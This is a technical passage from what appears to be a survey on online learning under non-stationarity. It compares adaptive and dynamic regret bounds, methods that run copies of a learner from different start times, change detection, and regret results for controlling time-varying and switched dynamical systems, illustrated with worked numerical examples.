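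Jacobsen and Orabona instead average the comparator over blocks of 1, 2, 4, 8 and more steps. For each block length, they pair neighbouring blocks and add up the squared differences between the paired averages. They then use the largest of these sums. This method increases the slopes' total by only a logarithmic factor. In the example, splitting the run into quarters gives block averages of 0.25, 0.75, 0.75 and 0.25. The sum for this block length is 0.5, which gives a bound of the correct order, √T.

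The equivalence is exact only for linear losses. A learner can replace a convex loss with its tangent line, but it then gives up the benefit of curvature. The impossibility result therefore does not rule out bounds that use squared path length for strongly convex losses, and such bounds exist when each comparator minimises that step's loss.

### Whether adaptive regret is the stronger notion

In prediction with expert advice, the learner and the comparator each divide their weight among a fixed set of predictors. Zhang, Lu and Yang report a common belief that adaptive regret is the more fundamental notion in this setting, because a bound on it implies a bound on dynamic regret. If the comparator's weight on one expert is plotted over time, the area under the curve can be cut into thin horizontal slices, each made up of intervals on which the comparator gives that expert a small constant weight.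 Because the losses are linear in the weights, the dynamic regret is a weighted sum of the regrets on these intervals, and adaptive regret limits each of them. Luo and Schapire proved a bound of this kind in 2015, measuring change by the sum of all increases in the comparator's weights on the experts.

For general convex losses, Zhang, Lu and Yang regard adaptive and dynamic regret as complementary and call it an open problem which of the two is more fundamental. *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* (2023) also describes their relationship as generally unclear. The answer depends on how we measure change. The table gives the rates for convex losses, omitting logarithmic factors.

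| Measure of change | From a strongly adaptive learner | Best possible |
|---|---|---|
| Number of segments, k | √(kT) | √(kT) |
| Functional variation | T^(2/3) V_T^(1/3) | T^(2/3) V_T^(1/3) |
| Path length, with a fixed comparator on each interval | T^(2/3) P_T^(1/3) | √(T(1 + P_T)) |
| Path length, with the random comparator | √(T(1 + P_T)) | √(T(1 + P_T)) |

If we measure change by the number of segments or by functional variation, strongly adaptive regret is the stronger notion, since a good bound on it yields a nearly optimal bound on dynamic regret. With path length, the gap in the third row was the reason to treat the two as complementary, but the reduction of Wang and colleagues closes most of it. They note that a strongly adaptive algorithm can replace the switching-regret algorithm in the reduction, with an extra factor of log T for convex losses. However, the algorithm must run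 on the surrogate losses, so the result does not cover every strongly adaptive learner that runs on the original ones.

Dynamic regret over the whole run is much less informative about intervals. If the comparator copies the learner's decisions outside an interval and stays at the best fixed decision inside it, the dynamic regret equals the learner's regret on that interval. But the bound √(T(1 + P_T)) is at least √T even if the learner hardly moves, so it gives no information about intervals shorter than √T rounds.

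Some methods control both notions directly. Zhang, Lu and Yang combine learners that cover intervals of different lengths, and prove that on every interval I ending at step s, the dynamic regret is at most of order

√(|I| · (log s + P_I)),

where P_I is the comparator's path length within the interval. If the comparator is constant, P_I is zero and this is a strongly adaptive bound. If the interval is the whole run, it is a dynamic regret bound within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. The proof uses only convexity, so it does not give the faster rates that curved losses permit.

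## Building a learner with low adaptive regret

The standard way to get low adaptive regret is to run many copies of an ordinary learner, each started at a different time, and to predict with a weighted average of their predictions. Copies started after a change of source have not been trained on data from the old source, so they soon predict better than the older copies and get more weight in the average.

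### Copies that start at different times

*Adaptive Algorithms for Online Optimization* (Hazan and Seshadhri, 2007) calls this method Follow-the-Leading-History. It works with any base learner that has low static regret. For a curved loss, step t runs as follows.

1. Start a new copy of the base learner, which ignores all data from before step t.
2. Give it weight 1/t, and multiply every older copy's weight by 1 − 1/t so that the total stays at 1.
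3. Predict the weighted average of the copies' predictions.
4. Observe the outcome, multiply each copy's weight by exp(−α · its loss), and rescale the weights to add up to 1.
5. Delete some copies according to a fixed schedule.

Here α is the constant from the definition of exp-concavity. If predictions and observations lie between −1 and 1, their difference z is at most 2 in absolute value. The function exp(−αz²) is concave as long as 2αz² ≤ 1, so the largest permitted value is α = 1/8.

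Suppose the source changes at step 1,000. An old copy holds nearly all the weight and loses 1 per step, while the copy that starts at step 1,000 loses 0.05 per step. The new copy starts with a weight of 1/1,000, and at each step its weight relative to the old copy's grows by a factor of exp(0.95/8), or about 1.126. Making room for later copies doesn't change this ratio, because it scales both weights equally. The new copy's weight equals the old copy's after about 58 steps. If the copies that start after it also lose 0.05 per step, the combined weight of the new copies matches the old copy's after about 40 steps.

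The same reasoning gives the guarantee. Exp-concavity ensures that when the learner loses more than a copy, that copy's weight grows by a factor of at least exp(α · the difference). The copy that started at step r began with weight 1/r, and by step s the later arrivals have diluted it by a further factor of r/s. Since no weight can exceed 1, the learner's total loss from r to s exceeds this copy's by at most

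ln(s)/α.

For s = 2,000 and α = 1/8, that is about 61. In *Efficient learning algorithms for changing environments*, Hazan and Seshadhri (2009) state a looser bound, (2/α)(ln r + ln |I|), where |I| is the length of the interval. For the interval from 1,000 to 2,000, it gives about 221. The regret on the interval is at most this excess plus the base learner's static regret. For curved losses both are logarithmic, so the adaptive regret is of order log T, which they describe as the best possible rate.

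### Pruning the copies

Without deletions, the learner would be running a million copies at step one million. Under the deletion schedule, which Hazan and Seshadhri credit to David Woodruff, a copy that starts at a step equal to an odd number times 2^k runs for another 2^(k+2) + 1 steps. A copy that starts at step 1,000 = 125 × 8 runs until step 1,033, while one that starts at step 1,024 = 2^10 runs until step 5,121. This schedule leaves about 40 copies running at step one million.

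On every interval I, at least one copy that started in the first half is still running at the end. That copy covers at least half of the interval, and the proof repeats the argument on the part before it started. This takes at most about log₂ |I| rounds, so the adaptive regret rises from order log T to order log² T.

Pruning also delays the recovery in the example. After step 1,033, the schedule deletes the copy started at step 1,000, when its weight is still about 6 per cent of the old copy's. The copy started at step 1,008 (63 × 16) lasts until step 1,073 and catches up with the old copy at around step 1,066.

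Hazan and Seshadhri tested the method on portfolios drawn from 50 stocks over 1,000 trading days. Their base learner was the online Newton step, a form of gradient descent that rescales its steps using the slopes it has already seen. Adding copies of this learner raised the annual yield by one to two percentage points, a relative increase of roughly a tenth. The test used only one historical period, so it is weak evidence of how large the gain would be elsewhere.

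The online Newton step suits exp-concave losses, and plain gradient descent is enough for strongly convex ones. *Dynamic Regret for Strongly Adaptive Methods and Optimality of Online KRR* (2021) confirms that both combinations are strongly adaptive. For losses that are only convex, the exponential update needs a learning rate in place of α. Hazan and Seshadhri use one rate for all copies at each step, and their regret bound grows with the length of the whole run, even for short intervals.

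### Geometric intervals

In *Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, Daniely, Gonen and Shalev-Shwartz (2015) solve this problem by giving each copy a fixed interval and a learning rate suited to it. For each k, they divide time into consecutive intervals of length 2^k, starting at step 2^k, and run one copy on each. At step t, ⌊log₂ t⌋ + 1 copies are running, or 20 at step one million.

A copy on an interval of length n has the learning rate η = 1/√n, or 1/2 if that is smaller. Its weight starts at η, and after each step the algorithm multiplies it by

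1 + η · (learner's loss − copy's loss).

The weights of short-lived copies therefore change quickly, while those of long-lived copies change slowly and are less sensitive to noise. The learner follows one copy at random, with probability proportional to its weight. For convex losses, using the weighted average of the copies' predictions instead does at least as well in expectation.

Any interval splits into intervals from this collection whose lengths at least double from one to the next and then at least halve. For example, steps 5 to 18 split into 5, 6–7, 8–15, 16–17 and 18, with lengths 1, 2, 8, 2 and 1. If the regret on each piece is proportional to the square root of its length, the total is proportional to 1 + √2 + √8 + √2 + 1, or about 7.7. The square root of the full length, 14, is about 3.7, so splitting the interval roughly doubles the bound. For longer intervals, the lengths still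 grow and shrink geometrically, so splitting increases the bound by at most a constant factor.

With gradient descent as the base learner, the regret on an interval I ending at step s is of order √|I| · log s, but the constants are large. For losses between 0 and 1, the theorem includes the term 40 log(s + 1) √|I|. Near step one million, this term alone exceeds |I| for every interval shorter than about 300,000 steps, even with natural logarithms. The bound therefore gives no information about those intervals, although the algorithm may adapt to them much faster than the theorem guarantees.

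*Online Learning for Changing Environments using Coin Betting* (Jun, Orabona and colleagues, 2017) keeps these intervals but removes the learning rates. The method gives each copy an imaginary gambler, who repeatedly bets part of their money that the copy will beat the learner. The size of each bet depends on earlier wins and losses, and the winnings determine the copy's weight. This reduces the order of the bound to √(|I| log s), which is lower by a factor of √(log s), or about 3.7 at step one million. In the paper's tests, the method also beat earlier ones at combining expert advice and at learning a distance measure.

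All these algorithms need each copy's loss, not just the learner's. A sequence learner can calculate these losses because it sees y_t after predicting. Daniely and colleagues prove that a learner that sees only its own loss cannot be strongly adaptive. *Online Control of Unknown Time-Varying Dynamical Systems* (Minasyan, Gradu and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar limit in control with partial information.

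### Reducing the cost per step

*Adaptive Regret of Convex and Smooth Functions* notes that the choice of intervals sets the balance between regret and computation. Lu and Hazan (2022), in *On the Computational Efficiency of Adaptive and Dynamic Regret Minimization*, reduce computation by starting long-lived copies less often. In their basic version, the lifespans grow like 2^(2^k) instead of 2^k, so the number of copies is of order log log T. But on an interval of length |I|, the schedule guarantees only that some copy covers the last √|I|/2 steps, which is 50 steps out of 10,000. The regret bound grows as |I|^(3/4), which for 10,000 steps is 1,000, compared with 100 for √|I|, before constants and logarithms.

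The saving also appears only in very long runs. Within a million steps, the lifespans are 4, 8, 32, 512 and 131,072, with up to four copies of each, for a total of up to 20 copies. Geometric intervals need no more than that. A more general version lowers the exponent to (1 + ε)/2, but the number of copies then grows as (log log T)/ε.

Another way to save time is to do less work for each copy. *Dual Adaptivity* (2025) points out that earlier adaptive methods compute at least order log t slopes at step t. The algorithms in *Efficient Methods for Non-stationary Online Learning* compute one slope, at the learner's own decision, and use it for every copy. They also reduce the projections per step from order log T to one without worsening the regret rate. A projection moves a decision back to the nearest permitted point, which can be slow. The copies therefore work in a simple ball that contains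 the permitted set, and the learner projects only their weighted average onto the set itself. The learner still runs many copies, and it saves little on projections if the permitted set is already a ball.

Xie, Wang and colleagues (2026) also use one slope per step in *Online Learning with Gradient-Variation Interval Regret*, and they improve the bound on stretches where the losses change little. Their bound depends on the gradient variation, which is the sum of the largest squared changes in the slope from each step to the next. For constant guesses with squared loss, a move of the target by Δ adds 4Δ². If the target jumps from 0 to 1 once in 1,000 steps, the gradient variation is 4. Its square root is 2, compared with about 32 for the square root of the interval's length.

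Noise removes most of this advantage. A thousand fair coin flips have a gradient variation of about 2,000, more than the length of the interval. When the learner predicts from past observations, the slope also depends on those observations, so it can vary even if the source is constant. The bound of Xie and colleagues therefore uses the smaller of the gradient variation and F_I, the total loss of the best fixed decision on the interval I. For a noiseless pendulum with one arm length, F_I is zero because an exact rule exists.

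Their algorithm also starts copies only when they seem necessary. It starts a new one when the learner's total loss since the last copy started passes a threshold, so a learner that predicts well runs few copies. However, the thresholds in the theorem are very high. For squared loss on [−1, 1], the threshold for the second copy is about 20,000, so a learner losing 1 at every step would wait about 20,000 steps for it. The theorem can still hold because its bound has an unspecified constant, but a practical version would need lower thresholds.

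The table compares the bounds for an interval of length τ ending at step s, omitting constants and factors specific to the base learner. F is the loss of the best fixed decision on the interval, F_s is the loss of the best fixed decision from the first step to step s, and G is the gradient variation on the interval.

| Method | Interval regret | Copies at step t | Slopes per step |
|---|---|---|---|
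| Hazan and Seshadhri, curved loss, no pruning | log s | t | one per copy |
| Hazan and Seshadhri, curved loss, pruned | log s · log τ | order log t | one per copy |
| Daniely and colleagues, convex loss | √τ · log s | ⌊log₂ t⌋ + 1 | one per copy |
| Jun and colleagues, convex loss | √(τ log s) | ⌊log₂ t⌋ + 1 | one per copy |
| Lu and Hazan, convex loss | τ^((1+ε)/2), with logarithms | order (log log T)/ε | one per copy |
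| Xie and colleagues, convex and smooth loss | smaller of √(τ log T) and √(min(G, F) · log F · log F_s) | order log F_t | one in total |

### Restarts, discounting and shared weight

A simpler learner restarts from scratch every B steps. Suppose the source changes four times in 10,000 steps, a fresh learner loses 10 in total before it predicts well, and an outdated one loses 1 per step. Relearning then adds 10 · 10,000/B to the loss, and waiting for the next restart adds up to 4B. The sum is smallest at B = 158, where it is about 1,260. A learner with a copy for every step and α = 1/8 loses at most 10 + 8 ln 10,000, or about 84, on each of the five stretches, which makes about 420 in total. Choosing B also requires knowing how often the source changes. If it never changes, restarting every 158 steps still adds about 630.

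Discounting avoids sudden restarts by multiplying the weight of all past data by a factor λ at each step. For a simple average, λ = 0.99 gives the same noise as a window of 199 readings, and the same lag behind a steadily rising target. If the target instead jumps by 1 and there is no noise, the discounted average has a total squared loss of about 50 while it recovers, compared with 67 for the window. The discounted average moves faster at first, when the error is largest, but after 199 steps it still gives 14 per cent of its weight to data from before the jump. It also requires storing only a running sum, rather than every reading in the window. But λ, like a window length, has to suit the rate of change.

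Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth's Fixed Share, from 1998, keeps the weight of each predictor in a fixed set from becoming too small. After every exponential update, the algorithm takes a small fraction of each predictor's weight and divides the total evenly among them all. Suppose there are ten predictors and α = 1/8. One predictor loses 0.95 per step more than the best for 1,000 steps, and then the two swap places. Without sharing, the predictor that was behind takes another 1,000 steps to regain equal weight. Sharing 0.1 per cent of the weight at each step reduces this to a little over 50.

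Fixed Share has regret of order √(mT(log N + log T)) for convex losses against a comparator that switches m times among N predictors. Jun and colleagues note that it needs m in advance to achieve this, whereas their own method reaches the same rate without it. Fixed Share works well when a good predictor for each source already exists, such as one rule for each arm of the pendulum. Otherwise, something still has to learn the new rule. Xie and colleagues cite a result that Hazan and Seshadhri's method is equivalent to Fixed Share for suitably curved losses.

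### Detecting a change and then restarting

A learner can also run a single copy and restart it when a statistical test signals a change. A common test, the cumulative sum, compares how likely each reading is under a changed source and under the old one. It adds up the logarithms of these likelihood ratios, resets the sum to zero whenever it becomes negative, and raises an alarm when it passes a threshold h. False alarms are then at least e^h steps apart on average, and the delay in detecting a real change is roughly h divided by the average log-likelihood ratio per step after the change.

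Suppose the readings have normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.5, and the size of any shift is known in advance. After a shift of size δ, the test statistic grows by δ²/(2 · 0.5²) = 2δ² per step on average, which gives the following delays.

| Size of shift | Delay, one false alarm per 10,000 steps | Delay, one false alarm per million steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18 steps | 28 steps |
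| 0.1 | 460 steps | 690 steps |

Making false alarms a hundred times rarer lengthens the delay by only half. The delay is longer for the small shift, but an outdated guess adds only δ² to the expected loss per step, so with one false alarm per 10,000 steps, the delay adds about 4.6 to the total expected loss for either shift. A false alarm adds the segment cost L again without any benefit, so the threshold should be higher when L is large.

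*ARCADE* (Yadav, Das and colleagues, 2025) avoids an all-or-nothing choice between continuing and restarting. It predicts a robot's motion. A neural network, trained beforehand and then frozen, turns the robot's state and commands into ℓ features. A linear layer predicts the motion from these features, and Bayesian linear regression updates the layer's weights during operation.

At each step, the system computes two versions of the weights. One assumes that nothing has changed and updates the weights as usual. The other assumes that the source has changed, so it keeps the current weights as a starting point but multiplies their precision, the inverse of their variance, by β², where β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.1, a thousand past observations then count for about as much as ten. Every possible history of changes leads to a different set of weights, so the system keeps only the few histories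 that best explain the data and averages their predictions according to how likely each history is. This is much like running copies of a learner with different starting times, except that a new history inherits part of the old fit.

For data with at most κ abrupt changes, Yadav and colleagues prove a regret of order

log T + κℓ log T

against the best linear layer for each stretch. They call this adaptive regret, but it is switching regret because it adds up over the whole run. The stated bound doesn't show how the result depends on β or on the number of histories kept, even though deleting the correct history could slow the recovery. Since the network stays frozen, the linear layer also can't adapt to a change that requires features the network lacks.

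They tested the system on a simulated cart balancing a pole, over ten runs of 120 steps. At steps 0, 40 and 80 they pushed the cart sideways and reduced the masses of the cart and the pole by 10 per cent. The accumulated prediction error was 5.83 with change detection, 10.28 without it, and 24.03 for a model that did not update. On real drone flights with a constant payload, where there was no abrupt change to detect, the error was 5,103, compared with 5,152 for the best competing method. The comparisons did not include a learner that runs copies from different starting times, so they don't show which approach adapts better.

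### Signs of failure

If copies start too rarely, the loss stays high after a shift until the schedule starts a suitable copy. Suppose the source changes at step 1,100 and the base learner needs 200 steps to learn it. With geometric intervals, the first copy that has no old data and runs for long enough starts at step 1,280. It predicts well from about step 1,480, but the schedule deletes it after step 1,535. An older copy may recover sooner if its old data have little effect on its predictions. If the loss repeatedly falls soon after scheduled starting times, rather than a fixed time after each shift, the schedule is probably causing the delay.

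If the base learner is too slow, even the copies that started right after a shift are still improving when the next shift arrives. For spectral filtering on the Lorenz system, the estimated start-up time was roughly 600 steps. If a source really took that long to learn and changed every 500 steps, no schedule for starting copies could help. Recording each copy's loss separately shows where the problem is. If every copy predicts badly, the base learner is too slow or can't represent the source. If one copy predicts well but the weighted average does not, the weights are adapting too slowly.

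If the assumed bounds on the loss are wrong, the weights can change too quickly or too slowly. The value α = 1/8 assumes that predictions and observations lie between −1 and 1. If they actually range from −10 to 10, α should be at most 1/800. With α = 1/8, a single step on which two copies' losses differ by 100 changes the ratio of their weights by a factor of about 270,000, so one outlier can leave a good copy with almost no weight. Conversely, if α = 1/800 is used for data between −1 and 1, the new copy in the example with the shift at step 1,000 needs about 5,800 steps to reach equal weight, instead of 58.

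Xie and colleagues provide a version that works without a known limit on how steep the losses can be. The algorithm predicts how each copy will perform relative to the learner and tracks the largest prediction error so far. When a larger error arrives, the algorithm scales it down to the previous maximum for that update and then raises the maximum. If the largest error so far is 1 and the next is 10, the update treats the 10 as 1, so the first outlier can't overturn the weights.

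## Carrying the guarantee over to a changing system

A few abrupt shifts barely weaken the fixed-source guarantee, because a copy of the learner that starts right after a shift receives data from only one source until the next shift. Gradual drift weakens it more because the source is never fixed for long. The bound on the loss per step then levels off at a value that depends on the drift rate instead of falling to zero. The bounds for shifts and drift below are this report's own calculations, and the drift bound assumes a regret guarantee that Dogariu and colleagues expect to hold but do not prove.

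### A few abrupt shifts

Suppose the source changes abruptly K times in T steps, which leaves K + 1 stretches with one fixed source each. The copy that starts on the first step of a stretch loses at most L, the cost of learning one source from scratch. The weighted average of all copies loses at most c log T more, where c is 8 if predictions and observations lie between −1 and 1. Adding up the stretches gives

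total loss ≤ (K + 1)(L + c log T).

If the sources differ in difficulty, L is the cost of the hardest one.

Let L be 10 and T a million, so that c log T is about 110. Four shifts then give a bound of about 600, or 0.0006 per step, and a hundred shifts give about 12,200, or 0.012 per step. With ten thousand shifts the bound exceeds a million, which makes it useless, because a learner that always predicts 0 loses at most 1 per step. The bound is therefore useful only if the stretches average well over 120 steps. Most of that 120 comes from not knowing when the shifts happen. A learner that was told of each shift could restart and lose only L per stretch.

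This calculation assumes one copy for every step. Under Hazan and Seshadhri's deletion schedule, a chain of up to about log₂ n copies covers a stretch of n steps, and each copy in the chain may have to learn the source from scratch. For five stretches of 200,000 steps, that raises the bound from 600 to about 10,600. This is still only about 0.01 per step.

The bound is loose when a shift leaves the old weights correct, because it allows for relearning the source after every shift. For example, if the pendulum's sensor switches its gain between 1/2 and 1 a hundred times, the exact two-weight rule loses at most 0.5 at each switch, or 50 in total. A copy that has been running from the start has low regret against that rule, so its loss is about 50 plus logarithmic terms, and the learner's loss is at most c log T more.

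### Gradual drift

When the source drifts, we cut the run into segments of length n and compare the learner on each segment with a frozen source, which keeps the maps from the segment's first step. A comparator that predicts the frozen source's observations has a loss equal to the squared gap between those observations and the real ones. We assume that the learner's loss on each segment exceeds this comparator's by at most L. The fixed-source theorem doesn't imply this, because no fixed source generates the data exactly.

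Suppose only the observation map drifts, at rate δ. The gap after j steps is at most jδ, and the squares add up to about δ²n³/3 over a segment. Dividing by n gives

loss per step ≤ L/n + δ²n²/3.

The first term is large when segments are short, because the learner relearns the source too often, and the second term is large when segments are long. Setting the derivative −L/n² + 2δ²n/3 to zero gives n³ = 3L/(2δ²). With L = 10 and δ = 0.001, n³ is 15 million, so n is about 247.

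The other two cases use the larger gaps derived earlier for drifting dynamics.

| What drifts | Gap after j steps | Bound on loss per step | Best n |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observation map | jδ | L/n + δ²n²/3 | (3L/(2δ²))^(1/3) |
| Non-expansive dynamics | δj²/2 | L/n + δ²n⁴/20 | (5L/δ²)^(1/5) |
| Dynamics contracting by a | jδ/(1−a) | L/n + δ²n²/(3(1−a)²) | (3L(1−a)²/(2δ²))^(1/3) |

With the same L and δ, and a = 0.9, the formulas give these values.

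| What drifts | Best n | Relearning | Drift | Loss per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation map | 247 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| Non-expansive dynamics | 35 | 0.29 | 0.07 | 0.36 |
| Dynamics contracting by 0.9 | 53 | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.28 |

Slowing the drift lowers the bound on loss much less when the dynamics drift than when the observation map does. When the observation map drifts, the bound is proportional to δ^(2/3), so reducing it tenfold requires drift about 32 times slower. When non-expansive dynamics drift, the bound is proportional to δ^(2/5), so the same reduction requires drift about 316 times slower.

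These figures describe a learner that restarts every n steps, which requires knowing the drift rate. A learner that runs many copies doesn't need to know the drift rate, but its guarantee replaces L with L + c log T. For 10,000 steps, this raises the term for each segment from 10 to about 84. The bounds become 0.25 for the observation map, 1.97 for non-expansive dynamics and 1.16 for contracting dynamics. The last two are worse than the guarantee for always predicting 0.

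### An observer that corrects itself

The frozen source is a poor comparator because its predictions don't use the observations. For the telescoping pendulum at unit amplitude, its error reaches about 1 after ten swings. The two-weight rule with its coefficient frozen at the start of the same ten swings has an error of about 0.0005 per frame, because it predicts each frame from the last two real observations.

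The observer from the fixed-source proof works in the same way. For a linear source with drifting dynamics, its error after j steps of a segment follows

e_{j+1} = (A − GC)e_j + w_j,

where A and C are the matrices at the start of the segment, G is the correction matrix and w_j is the effect of the drift so far, which is at most jδ. If A − GC shrinks every error by a factor b, then e_j is at most jδ/(1−b). This is the bound for contracting dynamics, but now the source itself doesn't have to contract. With b = 0.9, the loss per step falls from 0.36 to 0.28. With b = 0.5, the best segment length is about 155 and the loss is about 0.10. These figures keep L at 10, although a stronger correction can raise Q*, the constant for how hard the source is to follow from its outputs, and L grows with it.

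For linear sources, part of this argument is already proved. A system with a drifting matrix A_t is equivalent to one with a fixed matrix A and a disturbance (A_t − A)x_t. The linear theorem of Dogariu and colleagues covers such disturbances, and its bound includes a term proportional to (Q*/ρ)² times the sum of their squares, where ρ is the gap between the observer's slowly fading real modes and those that never fade. If Q* and the constants are 1 and ρ is 0.1, this gives the same 0.28 per step as before. If ρ is 0.01, the best bound is about 1.3, which is too large to be informative. The theorem's other terms also grow with the largest disturbance.

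The learner doesn't have to choose ρ, because the guarantee holds for the best value in hindsight that its filters and window of recent observations can support. In earlier versions of spectral filtering, constant disturbances of size w could build up to a prediction error of order Tw. Dogariu and colleagues reduce this to order w + 1/√T for fixed system constants, and they show that no method can get below order w if the disturbance is visible in the outputs. They leave disturbances to nonlinear systems for future work, so the calculation still depends on the assumption when the source is nonlinear and drifting.

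### Steering a system when the changes become known

Control theory offers proved results for changing systems, but it studies a harder task. A controller chooses an input u_t at each step, and the state moves according to

x_{t+1} = A_t x_t + B_t u_t + w_t.

The controller's loss depends on the state and the input. Regret compares this loss with the loss of policies, which are rules for choosing inputs.

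Gradu and colleagues study the case where the controller sees A_t and B_t after each action. It can then calculate the disturbance w_t and what would have happened under any other sequence of inputs. Their method, MARC, uses these calculations to simulate copies of a base controller, each started at a different time. It follows one copy at a time, chosen at random with probabilities based on past performance, and tends to stay with the same copy between steps.

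MARC stays with a copy because switching can add a lot of loss. An input affects later states, so the loss at one step depends on several past decisions, which is called a loss with memory. Gradu and colleagues prove that with memory, every algorithm has adaptive regret of order √T or more on some sequence of losses, even if the losses are strongly convex when the decision stays constant. Such losses allow logarithmic static regret even with memory, but adaptive regret that grows only as a power of log T is possible only without it.

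The proof shows that low adaptive regret forces a learner to move a lot. Suppose the best decision alternates between −1 and 1, in blocks several times as long as the adaptive regret R. A learner that stayed near the wrong value for a whole block would exceed R, so it has to move away from that value in every block. There are on the order of T/R blocks in a run of T steps, so the total movement is also of that order. For a million steps, an R of 100 forces movement of order 10,000. When losses have memory, movement can add to the loss, and the regret R and the movement T/R are equal when R is about √T, or 1,000 in this example.

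For strongly convex costs, MARC comes close to this limit. Its adaptive regret is of order √OPT, up to logarithmic factors, where OPT is the total cost of the best single policy over the whole run. If OPT is 10,000 over a million steps, √OPT is 100, while √T is 1,000. But one policy rarely suits the system both before and after a large change, so OPT then tends to grow in proportion to T, and the bound returns to √T. The theorem also requires the effect of past states to fade geometrically, either on its own or under a known controller, which excludes an uncontrolled frictionless pendulum.

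Gradu and colleagues tested MARC on balancing an inverted pendulum. Its base controller was GPC, which is designed for linear systems. Without noise, MARC solved the task only slightly more slowly than iLQR, a planning method that repeatedly approximates the nonlinear dynamics by linear ones. They then added a sinusoidal disturbance to the state during the middle third of the run. MARC adapted to this disturbance, which iLQR could not do. The comparison left out planning methods built to withstand noise. The disturbance also changed the state and not the pendulum's law of motion, so the experiment gives little evidence about a lasting change in f.

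### Steering a system when the changes stay unknown

Minasyan and colleagues remove the controller's knowledge of A_t and B_t. It sees only the next state and the cost, and this makes the problem fundamentally harder. Their measure of change, system variability, is based on the response G_t, which lists how strongly each past input affects the state at step t. On an interval I, the variability is

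Var_I = (1/|I|) Σ ‖G_t − average G‖²,

which is the variance of the response over the interval. If a single input's effect alternates between 0.9 and 1.1, the variability is 0.01.

The lower bound uses a simple system in which A_t is always zero, the cost function never changes, and each B_t is an independent random draw with standard deviation σ. For σ up to 1/8, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least a constant times σT against some policy, so the regret per step doesn't fall to zero unless σ does. One reason is that the controller observes only the sum B_t u_t + w_t and can't separate w_t from the random part of B_t u_t, while the policies it is compared with respond to w_t directly.

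Their algorithm nearly matches this bound. Some of the time it applies random inputs of 1 or −1 to measure the current response, and it combines estimates from different starting times as Hazan and Seshadhri's method does. Otherwise it controls the system using the current estimate. For a fixed policy class and number of inputs, its expected regret on any interval is at most of order

|I| √Var_I + T^(2/3),

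up to logarithmic factors. The second term comes from the random inputs. If the algorithm explores a fraction p of the time, exploration costs about pT and the remaining estimation error costs about √(T/p). The choice p = T^(−1/3) makes both equal to T^(2/3). In a run of a million steps, it explores about one per cent of the time and pays on the order of 10,000.

For a system that switches abruptly between fixed settings, the variability within each stretch is close to zero. If a million steps contain ten stretches, each with regret of order 10,000, the total regret is of order 100,000, or 0.1 per step. Dividing the run at the switches is essential, because half a million steps at 0.9 followed by half a million at 1.1 have the same variability over the whole run as the alternating sequence, but none within either half.

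The same approach applies to drift. If the response moves steadily by δ per step, its standard deviation over n steps is about 0.29δn, and the regret per step is of order 0.29δn + T^(2/3)/n. With a million steps and a total movement of 1, the best n is about 186,000 and the regret is about 0.11 per step, ignoring constants. The T^(2/3) term doesn't shrink with the interval, so the bound is uninformative for intervals much shorter than 10,000 steps.

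Changing dynamics also make it harder to choose a benchmark. For a fixed linear system, control theory has three common kinds of policy: one responds to the disturbances, one to the states that would have arisen without any input, and one to the actual states. The first two are equivalent and can approximate the third as closely as desired. Minasyan and colleagues prove that these relationships no longer hold when the system changes. For each kind, they find a changing system that some policy of that kind controls at zero cost, while every policy of the other two kinds has a cost proportional to T. A controller can therefore have low regret against one kind of policy and still do much worse than the best policy of another kind.

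### Which limits apply to a learner that only predicts

The √T lower bound for losses with memory does not apply to one-step prediction. A predictor may use a long window of past observations, but its earlier predictions did not influence those observations. Its loss depends only on the current prediction, so it can change its weights abruptly without a penalty. The adaptive regret bound of order log² T for curved losses therefore still holds.

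A guarantee for passive prediction no longer covers the whole system when predictions affect later data, because past decisions then influence later losses. For example, a learner that continues a sequence from its own output feeds its errors back into its inputs. Similarly, the user of a brain-computer interface sees where the decoder has put the cursor and corrects for it.

The T^(2/3) term comes from having to pay for information. Minasyan and colleagues isolate this in a simpler problem where the learner estimates a changing vector and pays λ whenever it asks for a noisy measurement. If it asks with probability p, its regret on an interval ending at step s is at most of order

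(1 + log s · log |I|)/p + λp|I|.

A sequence learner sees every observation without incurring extra loss, so we can set p = 1 and λ = 0, and only the logarithmic term remains. A controller that incurs loss each time it asks for information can't be strongly adaptive, because asking often enough to do well on short intervals would add too much loss over the whole run.

The counterpart of system variability in prediction affects the loss but not the regret. If each observation is an independent draw with standard deviation 0.1, every predictor, including the best constant, loses at least 0.01 per step on average, and the regret against that constant can stay logarithmic. In the control problem, the same spread produces regret proportional to T. Squared prediction loss also grows with the square of an error in the estimated response, whereas the controller's bound grows with the error itself.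 An error of 0.1 therefore adds 0.01 per step to the loss and on the order of 0.1 per step to the bound.

Some of the computational difficulty also comes from having to control the system rather than only predict it. Minasyan and colleagues prove that finding a nearly optimal rule of the form u_t = Kx_t for a changing system is NP-hard, even if there are no disturbances and the controller knows all the dynamics and costs in advance. The matrix K affects the states it is later applied to, so the total cost isn't convex in K. Spectral filtering avoids this problem because its weights multiply observations that are already fixed.

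### Switched nonlinear systems

In 2026, two papers extended the theory to nonlinear systems that switch. Wang and Tyagi (2026), in *Learning switched non-linear dynamical systems from a single trajectory*, study a source that chooses one of several maps, or modes, at random at each step:

X_{t+1} = f_{s(t+1)}(X_t) + noise.

The learner sees the state and the mode's label. For each mode, it fits the function with the smallest squared error on the steps where that mode was active.

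This source switches so often that the bound for K abrupt shifts is useless. With two modes that have probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, a run of 10,000 steps contains about 1,800 shifts, and at a cost of 84 each the bound is about 15 per step. But the labels let the learner keep what it knows about each mode and return to it later. What matters is how often each mode occurs, here 9,000 and 1,000 times. If mode i has probability p_i and the maps are linear in d dimensions, the expected squared error of the fitted map is at most of order

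d²S/(T p_i)

with high probability, where S measures how strongly the observations depend on one another. The bound for the rare mode is nine times as large as for the common one. For nonlinear maps with smoothness β greater than d/2, the rate is (S/(T p_i))^(2β/(2β+d)), up to logarithmic factors. With d = 3 and β = 3, the bound for the rare mode is 4.3 times as large.

The assumptions are restrictive. The learner has to see the full state, the mode at each step has to be independent of earlier modes, and a stability condition has to keep the state from growing large. In the linear case, the stability condition holds if every map shrinks all distances by some fixed factor, which the frictionless pendulum does not do. The error measures only how well the learner knows each map and leaves out the loss from not knowing the next mode. If the two maps give predictions that differ by 1, a learner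 that knows both perfectly but can't foresee the mode still loses 0.9 · 0.1 = 0.09 per step, in addition to the noise.

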